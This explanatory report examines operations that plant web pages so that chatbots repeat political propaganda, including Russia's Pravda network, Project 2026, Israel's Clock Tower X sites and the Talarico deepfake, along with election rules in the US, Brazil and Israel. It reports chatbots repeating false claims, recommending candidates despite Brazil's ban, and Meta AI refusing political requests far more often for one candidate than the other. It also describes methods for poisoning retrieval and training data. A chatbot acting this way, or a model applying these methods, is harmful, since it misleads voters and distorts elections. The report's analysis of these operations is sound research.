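Human visitors often miss such cues too. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* cites a Yale study that found people often trust fake local news sites more than real ones. Wardle, whom AARP interviewed, says the fake sites load quickly and have no paywalls or pop-up ads. Many readers would count these features in a site's favour.

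### When US law requires a name

Federal campaign law has no general rule against calling a campaign site a newspaper. Its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation targets people who falsely claim to act for a candidate or party. Otherwise the law mostly regulates who pays for a message and where it appears.

Federal Election Commission rules require a political committee, such as a candidate's campaign or a super PAC, to state on its public website who paid for the site. Other people and groups need an online disclaimer only when they pay to place a message on someone else's website, app or advertising platform and the message expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate or asks for contributions. The Commission exempted most unpaid internet content in 2006 and kept the exemption when it updated its digital advertising rules in 2022.

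Planted pages fit that exemption well because their operator pays nobody to place them in ChatGPT's answers. A private citizen or a company could publish "vote for McCann" on their own site without a disclaimer, even if a chatbot later retrieved the page. An advertisement bought inside a chatbot would be different because its placement is paid for. If a super PAC built the Beacon and left its name off, the PAC broke the rule when it published the site, whether or not any chatbot ever cited the site.

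Separately, anyone other than a political committee who spends more than $250 on independent messages that expressly urge a vote in a given federal election must report the spending. The network's opinion articles, which told people how to vote, would probably count, while a "news" story praising McCann's plans might not.

But the network may have cost too little to reach the threshold. At AutoBait's prices, its pages would have cost about $1,000, and 37 domain names at about $10 each would add $370. Even if the whole sum was spent on the ten House races with their own newspapers, it would come to about $140 per race. Paid staff or consultants could easily push that above $250, but individuals who do such work online without pay are exempt.

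Where reports exist, they can expose a network's backers. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million* used financial disclosures to trace money that went to the Metric Media network in 2021 and 2022.

Posing as a newspaper may help legally as well as persuade readers, because the law exempts news stories and editorials from the spending rules unless a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. Columbia Journalism Review (2024) reported that Star Spangled Media, the company behind a site that looked local and promoted Democrats, had sought this exemption. The Commission considers whether a publisher is really a press organisation and is acting as one, so a site whose 16 stories all concern the same candidate would have a weak claim to the exemption.

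The law is less settled on the cost of producing unpaid content. Correct the Record, a super PAC that openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, argued that the Commission's internet exemption covered the research and staff behind its online posts as well as the posts themselves. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had applied the exemption too broadly to the group. The exemption's scope matters for planted websites because almost all of their cost comes from producing the pages.

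State rules matter mainly for the network's council, judicial and secretary of state candidates, because federal law largely overrides state campaign finance law in congressional races. Texas, one of the 14 states where VisionHeight reported activity, treats website messages as political advertising and requires those that expressly urge a vote to disclose who paid for them. Michigan's rule refers to billboards, pamphlets and "other printed matter", and it exempts individuals who act independently of candidates and committees, so it may not apply to whoever ran the Wolverine State Report.

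Deepfake laws are unlikely to fill the gap, partly because the network's articles were text. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that 29 US states ban political deepfakes or require disclosure of AI-made content, but that these laws do not affect how chatbots describe candidates.

A state law requiring names on such pages would also raise a constitutional question. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld disclaimer requirements for political broadcasts. Neither decision settles whether a state may require a disclaimer on an unpaid website written mainly for chatbots. A state could argue that *McIntyre* protects writers who withhold their names, but that the Beacon's operator went further by giving a false one.

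## Do governments plant material for chatbots too?

Yes. Israel has paid an American firm for websites meant to influence chatbots' answers, and the contract is public. Leaked Russian documents contain similar plans for Germany and Armenia. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network probably has the same purpose, although researchers have only inferred this from how it publishes. The effects of these efforts are much less certain, and the sharpest disagreement is over Pravda's.

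### The Pravda network

Pravda is a group of about 150 news sites run from Moscow. Sadeghi reports that it publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, none of them original. It copies them from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other propaganda outlets, so adding another site costs very little.

Many researchers believe that the Pravda network is trying to reach AI systems rather than people. They call this LLM grooming. Strictly, the term means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn it in training, but people also use it when a chatbot finds the pages in a web search. John Mark Dougan, an American who runs fake news sites from Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark shows that Russian propagandists had the idea, but he is not known to have been speaking for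 the network's operators.

Chatbots do pick up the network's articles. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported finding them in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. How often this happens, and why, is disputed.

### Why one test found 33 percent and another 5 percent

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, which it had also used in an audit the year before: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact in about a third of the 450 answers. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda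 in AI Chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They tested four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok) with both broad and narrow questions. A broad question might be about the supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a claim that journalists have debunked many times, and a narrow one about a NATO facility in a particular Ukrainian town. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to Pravda sites, and most of those included a warning that the source was disputed or unverified.

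The choice of chatbots can't explain much of the gap. All four were also among the ten NewsGuard tested. If those four had repeated false claims 5 percent of the time in NewsGuard's test too, the other six would have had to average about 52 percent for the overall rate to reach a third.

The prompts probably matter more. A chatbot that answered every neutral and leading question correctly, but always obeyed the malign actor, would score 33 percent on NewsGuard's test. That weakness would help propagandists write their material, but the chatbot would not have misled anyone who asked an honest question. NewsGuard also tested only claims it knew Pravda had promoted, while Alyukov and colleagues included subjects with plenty of reliable coverage.

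The two tests were much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 answers, or about 12 percent, compared with 8 percent in the later study. By NewsGuard's figures, well over half of the roughly 150 false answers had no link to Pravda. The chatbots may have learned those claims from Pravda in training, found them on another site, or followed the prompt.

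Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained their results better than grooming did. If Pravda had changed what the models learned, its influence should have shown up in answers to broad questions as well as narrow ones, but they found its links mostly in answers to narrow questions, where a search turns up little else.

A test by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses websites for disinformation, points to the same conclusion. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it had first established were data voids. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71 percent of another 128. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because "contested" is a looser standard than "false". But the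 choice of topics must account for much of the difference, because asking only about data voids will produce a high rate even if chatbots handle most questions about Russia well.

Language has a similar effect. Sadeghi points to tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Pravda competes with fewer reliable sources in those languages.

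The two explanations partly overlap. A network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week will fill many data voids, whether or not it set out to find them, and a false answer is just as bad for the user when a gap in coverage caused it. However, the Harvard Kennedy School study does undermine the claim that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers about Russia in general.

When NewsGuard ran another audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same falsehoods, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi infers that the false claims have saturated the web, so blocking one network's addresses does little good. Her reading is reasonable, but it also implies that Pravda itself matters less, since the chatbots could apparently find the same claims without it.

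### Has Pravda reached the training data?

The nearest public substitute for AI companies' private training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies roughly two billion web pages a month and supplies training text to many AI developers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

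That is rapid growth, but even 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002 percent of one month's crawl. Developers also filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab nevertheless argues that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future answers, though the rest of its research supports a more cautious conclusion.

The researchers tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised by giving it the first sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories. The web archive Common Crawl had copied that article at least 17 times. But the same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000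 of the site's pages. A model therefore does not necessarily learn a page that is in Common Crawl.

The researchers could not run a useful test on Pravda because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. Completing an RT article from its first sentence would show that a model has stored the text, but the model may still answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories exist.

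Chance also plays a large part. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads pro-Beijing material, built pages whose text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. The operators of VisionHeight's network prepared much better for machines by giving every site a plain-text list of its articles.

### Project 2026 and CopyCop

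The best evidence of Russian intentions comes from leaked files. VSquare reports that Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other media, and that they point to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm already under American, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg article, describes 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. They include plans, called Project 2026, for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape how people and chatbots understand politics.

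The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they thought so. Osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* reports that Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University said the same to a German news site. Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed, nearly all on one Russian server. The agency and the Kremlin's spokesman did not respond to Bloomberg.

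The most ambitious plan was for Germany. In a planning document dated 15 January, the agency counted 200,000 web pages as already created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Bloomberg reports a target of 100 edited articles a month, while Osna.fm reports 500. Editing every page would take about 167 years at the lower rate and 33 years at the higher one. If the German site was a Wikipedia clone like the one planned for Armenia, nearly all of its pages would have been ordinary encyclopedia entries, and only a small share would have contained propaganda. The agency's figures also warrant some scepticism because it had an interest in impressing the officials who approved its funding.

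A proposal by the agency dated 14 April 2026, less than two months before Armenia's election, described a copy of Wikipedia that would falsely accuse a leading politician of crimes. Baker and Bengani found three sites with Armenian material copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. One of the sites had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The sites dated from January, three months before the proposal, so they may have been a trial or a related project. Their hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target of false Russian stories, won decisively. No one has reported a chatbot citing the sites.

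Some accounts attribute thousands of fake websites to Project 2026. That figure appears in the OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents. Bloomberg's article does not include it. The summary may have misreported 200,000 pages as thousands of sites.

CopyCop, the network that registered 120 websites in three days, has more documented sites. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* counts more than 300 and names Dougan as the network's leader. CopyCop writes its articles with versions of Meta's Llama 3 that have had their safeguards removed and run on its own machines, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. The summary doesn't indicate that CopyCop built the sites to influence chatbots, though Dougan's remark in Moscow suggests that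 he would welcome that effect.

Such sites can reach chatbots even if they were made for people. In July 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from Storm-1516, whose imitation local papers included the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". The chatbots repeated the stories in 31.75 percent of answers, almost the same rate as in the later test on Pravda. The comparison is loose because the claims and the chatbots had changed, but it doesn't suggest that Pravda gained much by publishing for machines.

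### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Israel's effort is easier to document because American law requires people who do public relations for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who was Donald Trump's campaign manager for most of the 2020 race. Its contract is with Havas Media Germany, part of the French advertising group Havas, and lists the State of Israel as the supervising body, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). The parties signed it on 8 September 2025.

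The contract provides for the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, so this presumably means getting ChatGPT and similar systems to describe events in Israel's preferred terms. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the contract measures the firm's performance by the "sentiment movement" it achieves, meaning changes in people's attitudes.

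The $46.5 million contract that reports usually mention covers much more than chatbots. The firm also had to deliver at least 50 million views of paid media a month and place messages with Salem Media Network, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. The websites carried hundreds of posts, but such posts cost little to make, so the contract's value is a poor measure of the effort aimed at AI.

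Clock Tower X created ten or eleven websites, depending on the count. Allyvia promotes the military alliance between the United States and Israel, Paxpoint presents Israel as committed to peace, and others offer fact-checks or legal commentary. The sites look independent, but a notice at the bottom of each states that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. They cover Gaza, Iran and the alliance, and they address Americans rather than voters in Israel's own election.

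Parscale defended the work. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner, pointing out that the filings were public. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in search and AI systems. The Israeli embassy, OpenAI and Salem did not respond to the newspaper, and Google declined to comment. Havas did not respond to Responsible Statecraft.

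A second Israeli project was less open. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026) reports that the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, supposedly an American think tank, published 124 research papers between 6 and 14 August 2026. The papers totaled more than 560,000 words and named no researchers. Nearly all the titles were questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel was starving the people of Gaza. The institute at first claimed to have no outside funding. The Guardian then connected it to Piro, a New York company whose filings showed it was working for Israel's government advertising agency through Havas. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) also describes the papers as AI-written.

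### What Drop Site's analysis can show

In July 2026 the investigative outlet Drop Site News reported that Parscale's plan was working. It relied on disinformation experts who had reviewed chatbots' answers and the results of a search of Common Crawl.

When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel, Perplexity answered "Yes" and its top source was Allyvia. Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Web retrieval can therefore bring the material to users without any sign of who paid for it. But the published account gives no citation rate, and Drop Site's question closely matched Allyvia's subject. The Washington Examiner had earlier tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

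Drop Site also asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. Because the question named the site, this tested whether chatbots pass on the legal notice that Parscale relies on in his defence. It doesn't show how often the site comes up unprompted.

Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah replied that the product gives people citations and links from several sources so that they can read the originals and reach their own conclusions, according to *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), Correio do Brasil's Portuguese version of the investigation. The linked Allyvia page did disclose who was behind it, at the bottom. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources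 and tries to make such cases less likely.

To investigate training data, Drop Site used Anthropic's Claude Fable to search Common Crawl's monthly copies for Parscale's sites, then checked a sample by hand. The sites had begun to appear in the archive early in 2026, so future models could learn from them. This doesn't establish that any company kept the pages after filtering, that any model learned from them, or that a model's opinions changed as a result. DFRLab failed to recover anything from nearly 10,000 archived pages of Reliable Russian News, which is a reason not to assume that archived pages influence models.

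Drop Site also cited Anthropic's finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a model, but that result has little bearing on a subject as heavily covered as Gaza. A better test would be to ask a model, with search switched off, about claims that appear only on Parscale's sites, and compare its answers with those of a model trained before the sites existed.

The Quincy Institute notes that Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" with popular AI systems but declined to provide data. Clock Tower X has a reason to tell its client that the work is succeeding, and critics have their own reasons to agree. The evidence supports only the claim that the sites reached some users of at least two chatbots through web search.

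### The Talarico video

A fake video about James Talarico, the Texas Senate nominee, reached chatbots in less than a day. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the operation began in September 2026, when someone opened an account on X under a real man's name and photograph. Whoever ran the account then waited about a month.

On 20 October it posted a video in which the man appeared to accuse Talarico, a former San Antonio schoolteacher, of assaulting him in 2012, when he was a pupil. The accusation was made up. The man told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me", and San Antonio police had no report of such an incident. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) also reports his denial.

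Shalev writes that fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. More than 850,000 people saw it in the first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. On 21 October the network analysis company Graphika attributed the video to the group Storm-1516 with high confidence. Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

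That same morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. An accusation did exist, but it came from a fabricated person, so an accurate answer had to add that the video was probably fake and that the real man had disowned it.

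In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms. Neither replied to NewsGuard's requests for comment, and neither is known to have announced a correction. The answers may have improved once the chatbots could retrieve fact-checks and Graphika's report, but no published test shows whether or when they improved.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations that foreign operations do best when they borrow the credibility of someone the audience already trusts. In 2016 Russia used an invented journalist to place articles on independent news sites. In 2020 it recruited real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it secretly paid popular American influencers. She describes chatbots as the latest such channel, because they gave the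 claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

The argument about credibility is plausible, since a voter may distrust a month-old account on X and still believe Google. Brandt has less support for adding that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than social media could. The video's audience on X is known, but nobody has counted the people who asked a chatbot about it. Many of them had presumably heard the rumour already and were trying to check it. The chatbot's error could do them particular harm by confirming a story they had doubted.

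She also acknowledges that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots. The group made a video for people to watch on social media, and AI tools then mishandled a breaking story about which there was little reliable information. The case is therefore good evidence that a state's falsehood can end up in chatbots' answers, but weak evidence that the state planned this.

### How state and partisan efforts compare

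| Effort | Documented scale | Were chatbots the target? | How investigators identified who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 150 sites, tens of thousands of articles a week | Probably | Work by several research groups |
| Project 2026 | 42 confirmed sites, 200,000 pages claimed for Germany | Yes, along with human readers | Leaked files and server records |
| CopyCop | More than 300 sites | Unclear | Work by security researchers |
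| Clock Tower X | 10 or 11 sites, hundreds of posts | Yes | Contract filed with the US government |
| Storm-1516's Talarico video | A video spread through X | Unclear | Graphika's analysis |
| VisionHeight's network | 37 sites, later 460 pages in 14 states | Almost certainly | Unidentified |

States can work on a far larger scale. If Pravda publishes even 20,000 articles a week, it produces as many pages in about four hours as VisionHeight's whole network contains. But volume appears to matter less than the choice of subject. ChatGPT cited the American network in its answers to about half of NPR's questions about little-known races, while the two tests of Pravda found links to it in 8 and 12 percent of answers. The questions differed too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the theory of data voids.

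Governments and partisan operators usually have different aims too. Russia and Israel mostly want to change how chatbots describe a war or an alliance, while a partisan operator needs to influence one race before election day. The plan for Armenia and the attack on Talarico show that Russia sometimes works to election deadlines as well. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, described a wider Russian campaign against candidates in the midterms.

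Material is easiest to trace to a government that has complied with the law. In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson identified nine of Clock Tower X's brands from roughly 100 official filings. Filings also exposed the Hanover Institute, whose website had denied having outside funding. Russia's operators file nothing, so investigators have needed leaks, server records and years of experience with the same groups.

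An American who builds partisan sites cheaply may have nothing to file either, and no research group has spent years following such sites, so more is known about who paid for Allyvia than about who built the Kalamazoo Beacon. But the comparison is skewed because the table includes a state operation only after someone has traced it to a state. VisionHeight's network could still turn out to be a state operation.

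## Did the same thing happen in Brazil and Israel?

The same thing may have happened in Brazil and Israel, but the evidence so far doesn't show it. The known planted websites that targeted these three elections through chatbots were American. In Brazil and Israel, researchers and journalists found chatbots recommending candidates and getting facts wrong, as well as fake images and suspicious accounts on social media. All of that can happen without anyone building websites for chatbots to repeat.

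Such sites may still have existed in Brazil and Israel. Most testers there wanted to know whether a chatbot would pick a candidate, so they had less reason to trace the web pages behind its answer. VisionHeight's evidence in the United States came largely from the sites' settings, wording and registration records, which a test of chatbots' answers would not examine.

### Brazil's ban on chatbot recommendations

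The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections and writes many of the detailed rules for them. In January 2026 its head, Justice Cármen Lúcia, warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote. In March the court issued new rules that, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), forbid chatbots to recommend, rank or give opinions about candidates and parties, even when a user asks. The court also made platforms more liable for false content.

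*Boca de IA* (2026), a project of the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, explains that Resolution 23.755/2026 bars AI tools from directly or indirectly influencing a voter's choice, including by suggesting or prioritising a candidate or showing any other kind of favouritism. This rule is hard to obey literally, because a chatbot that lists the candidates has to put someone first, and an accurate answer about who wants to cut taxes helps that candidate with voters who want lower taxes.

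ChatGPT's answer to NPR that Sean McCann had the "Most detailed published affordability plan" would probably have broken this rule. The ban therefore removes one of the main benefits of a planted site, which is getting a chatbot to put a candidate first. But it applies to the chatbot's answer and not to the pages the answer draws on, so a planted page could still supply a false detail for a neutral-sounding summary of someone's record.

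The rules set no specific penalties. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but that the amount was not fixed in advance and a company could challenge it.

### The first tests

In the weeks after the court issued the rules, AFP asked chatbots who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked politicians. ChatGPT named Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as "technically" the best options, although Tarcísio, the governor of São Paulo, had already ruled out running for president. Lula came between second and fifth on the lists, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or did not appear.

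The test established that the chatbots were breaking the new rules. It is much weaker evidence of whom they favoured, because AFP doesn't report how many times it asked, and asking again might have produced a different order. Neither of the men who later reached the runoff ranked high in the lists, so it also seems unlikely that the lists were the work of either campaign.

OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google replied that Gemini's answers depend on the user's prompt and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. That reply doesn't address the rule, which forbids the ranking regardless of whose views it reflects.

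Ekō, an international group that campaigns on corporate accountability, ran a more systematic test between 24 June and 1 July. According to *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região, the researchers created three profiles of Brazilian voters with different political leanings and used each one to ask ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions. That makes 300 answers if they asked each chatbot each question once per profile. The questions ranged from basic voting rules to popular conspiracy theories about the electoral process.

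The chatbots usually recommended a candidate who matched the voter's profile. Grok told the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro, adding that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with that profile, and told the progressive voter to choose Lula. These answers broke the rule, as AFP's lists did, but they are weak evidence of manipulation. A successful planted page would tend to push all users towards the same candidate, whereas Grok gave each user the answer they seemed to want.

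The factual errors had no consistent slant either. Meta AI wrongly stated that former president Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor imprisoned over the attempted coup. It also stated that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had confirmed payments between Flávio Bolsonaro and Daniel Vorcaro, a banker at the centre of a fraud scandal, but the inquiry had ended months before the two men's relationship became public. The first error, which helps the Bolsonaro family, could come from outdated training data. The second harms the family and looks more like the model combined two real news stories into a false one.

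*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported Ekō's study for the newspaper Correio Braziliense, whose own test also found differences between the chatbots. *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, treats the study as proof of actual harm, although the "voters" were test profiles that researchers had created. The study is good evidence that real voters could have received such answers, but it can't establish how many did.

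### Did the chatbots improve?

On 2 September the court's unit for countering disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to suggest candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasted this with a new study of eight chatbots, which suggested that the court's assessment was too generous. The newsletter reported that the chatbots are built to avoid endorsements, but that the right prompt can change this.

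Two larger studies seem to disagree in the same way. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) described an analysis of 1,679 conversations in which AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, suggested candidates. Ten days later, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported that the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, had found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone.

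The length of the conversations may explain part of the difference. The 1,679 conversations contained 18,360 answers, or about 11 each. A chatbot that refuses a direct question may still name someone after ten more messages about the user's values. An official who asked once and was refused would conclude that the chatbot was behaving responsibly, but a researcher who kept talking might see it recommend a candidate. Voters presumably have both short and long conversations, so neither kind of test shows how often chatbots recommended candidates to the public.

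FGV also found that when an answer named both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula came first 98.7 percent of the time. Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Listing the sitting president first would produce the same pattern, but alphabetical order would not, since "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" both come before "Lula".

InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, studied how AI tools answered election-related requests and found that they had reinforced distrust of the electoral system, according to Mori (2026) in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*. The Brazilian Report also reported that chatbots got most election facts right but cast doubt on the voting machines.

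This Brazilian result looks the most like successful seeding, because politicians have exploited doubts about the voting machines for years. The electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the voting system during the 2022 campaign. But his claims attracted enormous coverage, so a model could have picked up the doubts from ordinary news and social media without anyone planting a page for a chatbot to find.

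### Enforcement and the fine against Meta

Electoral prosecutors opened an inquiry into whether companies with generative AI systems were breaking the election rules. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports that the prosecutors asked the court to share what it had learned in its meetings with the companies.

In October the court asked Google for an explanation. Fraga (2026), in *TSE cobra explicações do Google após IA atribuir falas falsas a Lula*, describes a complaint that Gemini and Google's AI Mode had attributed false statements to the president. The case would resemble those in the United States if the chatbot linked to an obscure website that carried the invented quotations, but not if the model made them up or misread a genuine article. The complaint alone doesn't establish which happened, so of all the Brazilian cases, this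 one most needs its sources checked.

The most substantial action was against Meta. According to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026), the coalition backing Lula's re-election brought a case accusing the company of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts and failing in several other duties during the campaign. The court issued an urgent order with 17 requirements that applied until the end of the runoff. One required Meta AI to apply the same criteria to both candidates.

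According to Meta's own data, cited in the court's ruling (TSE, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*), Meta AI refused 24.7 percent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 percent of requests about the other before Meta took corrective measures. The ruling's summary does not name the candidates. Meta AI therefore answered about 75 percent of requests about the first candidate and 2 percent about the second, a ratio of roughly 40 to one.

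An imbalance that large, which arose inside the company's own system, could matter more to voters than a few planted pages. It also exposes a weakness in regulating chatbots by making them refuse political questions. Refusing all of them treats the candidates equally, but a chatbot whose filter catches only questions about one candidate may never recommend anybody and still leave voters with information about only one side.

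On 10 November, 16 days after the runoff, the judges unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (Emerenciano, 2026, *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais*). The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and 1 million a day for six. In April, Rais had expected this kind of daily fine, but the court imposed it for disobeying an order, not for a chatbot's recommendation.

In setting the fine, the court considered Meta's conduct as a whole, including late and incomplete compliance, so the full amount was not a penalty for Meta AI alone. The court complained that Meta had supplied information in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or in generic statements. It also said that the fine was unrelated to any intention to favour a candidate. Proving intent would have required stronger evidence than this fast procedure allowed. The unequal refusals are therefore well documented,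 but there is no finding that Meta or anyone else manipulated the chatbot for partisan reasons.

### Fake images and suspect accounts in Brazil

The same ruling contains evidence about social media. Lula's coalition had pointed to a network of 255 profiles it considered inauthentic, and the court ordered Meta to finish investigating them, which Meta did after the deadline. The court also had Meta check whether 1,204 posts carried the required labels for AI-made content. These numbers show the size of the complaint, not how many fake accounts or deepfakes the court found.

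Some campaign use of AI was quite open. Orr Bueno (2026), in *‘Digital Armies’ and Disinformation*, describes an AI-generated avatar of Jair Bolsonaro that addressed a rally for his son in São Paulo in July. The people watching presumably knew that the former president was not on stage. An avatar can still attribute words to someone who never said them, but the son's campaign was hardly using this one to hide who was speaking.

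One fake did involve a chatbot. In March, AFP's fact-checkers established that an image of Flávio Bolsonaro with Vorcaro was fake, but Grok told users who were trying to check it that it was real and supplied a date for the supposed meeting. Flávio Bolsonaro had urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is." In Texas, a chatbot also confirmed the fake Talarico video to users who were trying to check it.

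### How many Israelis planned to ask?

The Jerusalem Post's *Quarter of Israelis consider using AI for election votes, survey shows* reports that 25 percent of the 1,005 people surveyed by the Israel Internet Association said they were considering or intended to use AI tools "or another online service" to help them decide how to vote. That figure may include people who planned to use only a newspaper's party-matching quiz, so it is slightly too simple to say that a quarter of Israelis were considering chatbots as voting advisers.

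The Israeli survey also measured intentions, and some respondents may not have acted on them. Kahan, the ynet journalist, cites an October Pew Research Center survey in which about 8 percent of Americans said they had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 40 percent had asked for a voting recommendation, or about 3 percent of all Americans. The Israeli share may well have been higher, but the Israeli survey's 25 percent is probably an upper limit on how many followed through before the election.

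About 71 percent of the survey's respondents said they had encountered false information about the elections online at least occasionally, and 56.8 percent said the same of fake or impersonating accounts. Reports of false information varied little by politics, at 73.3 percent on the right, 69.5 percent in the centre and 68.9 percent on the left. These figures are based on respondents' own judgements. A voter may call a true story false because it hurts their party, and may not notice a convincing fake.

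The association advised voters to use chatbots for research and comparison but not to ask them, "Who should I vote for?"

### What Israeli officials warned about

On 12 October, Dean Livne, the acting director general of Israel's Central Elections Committee, told voters not to consult AI about their vote. He said that anyone who asks from a different profile will get a different answer, and that some answers will be biased because chatbots scan the internet without knowing what is true (Ettinger, *Don't Consult Artificial Intelligence About Voting*, ynet, 2026).

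Planted websites exploit the weakness described in the second half of that explanation, but that weakness doesn't account for the first half. If two voters ask at the same moment, the chatbot draws on much the same internet for both, so any difference in their answers is more likely to come from chance or from what the chatbot has stored about each of them.

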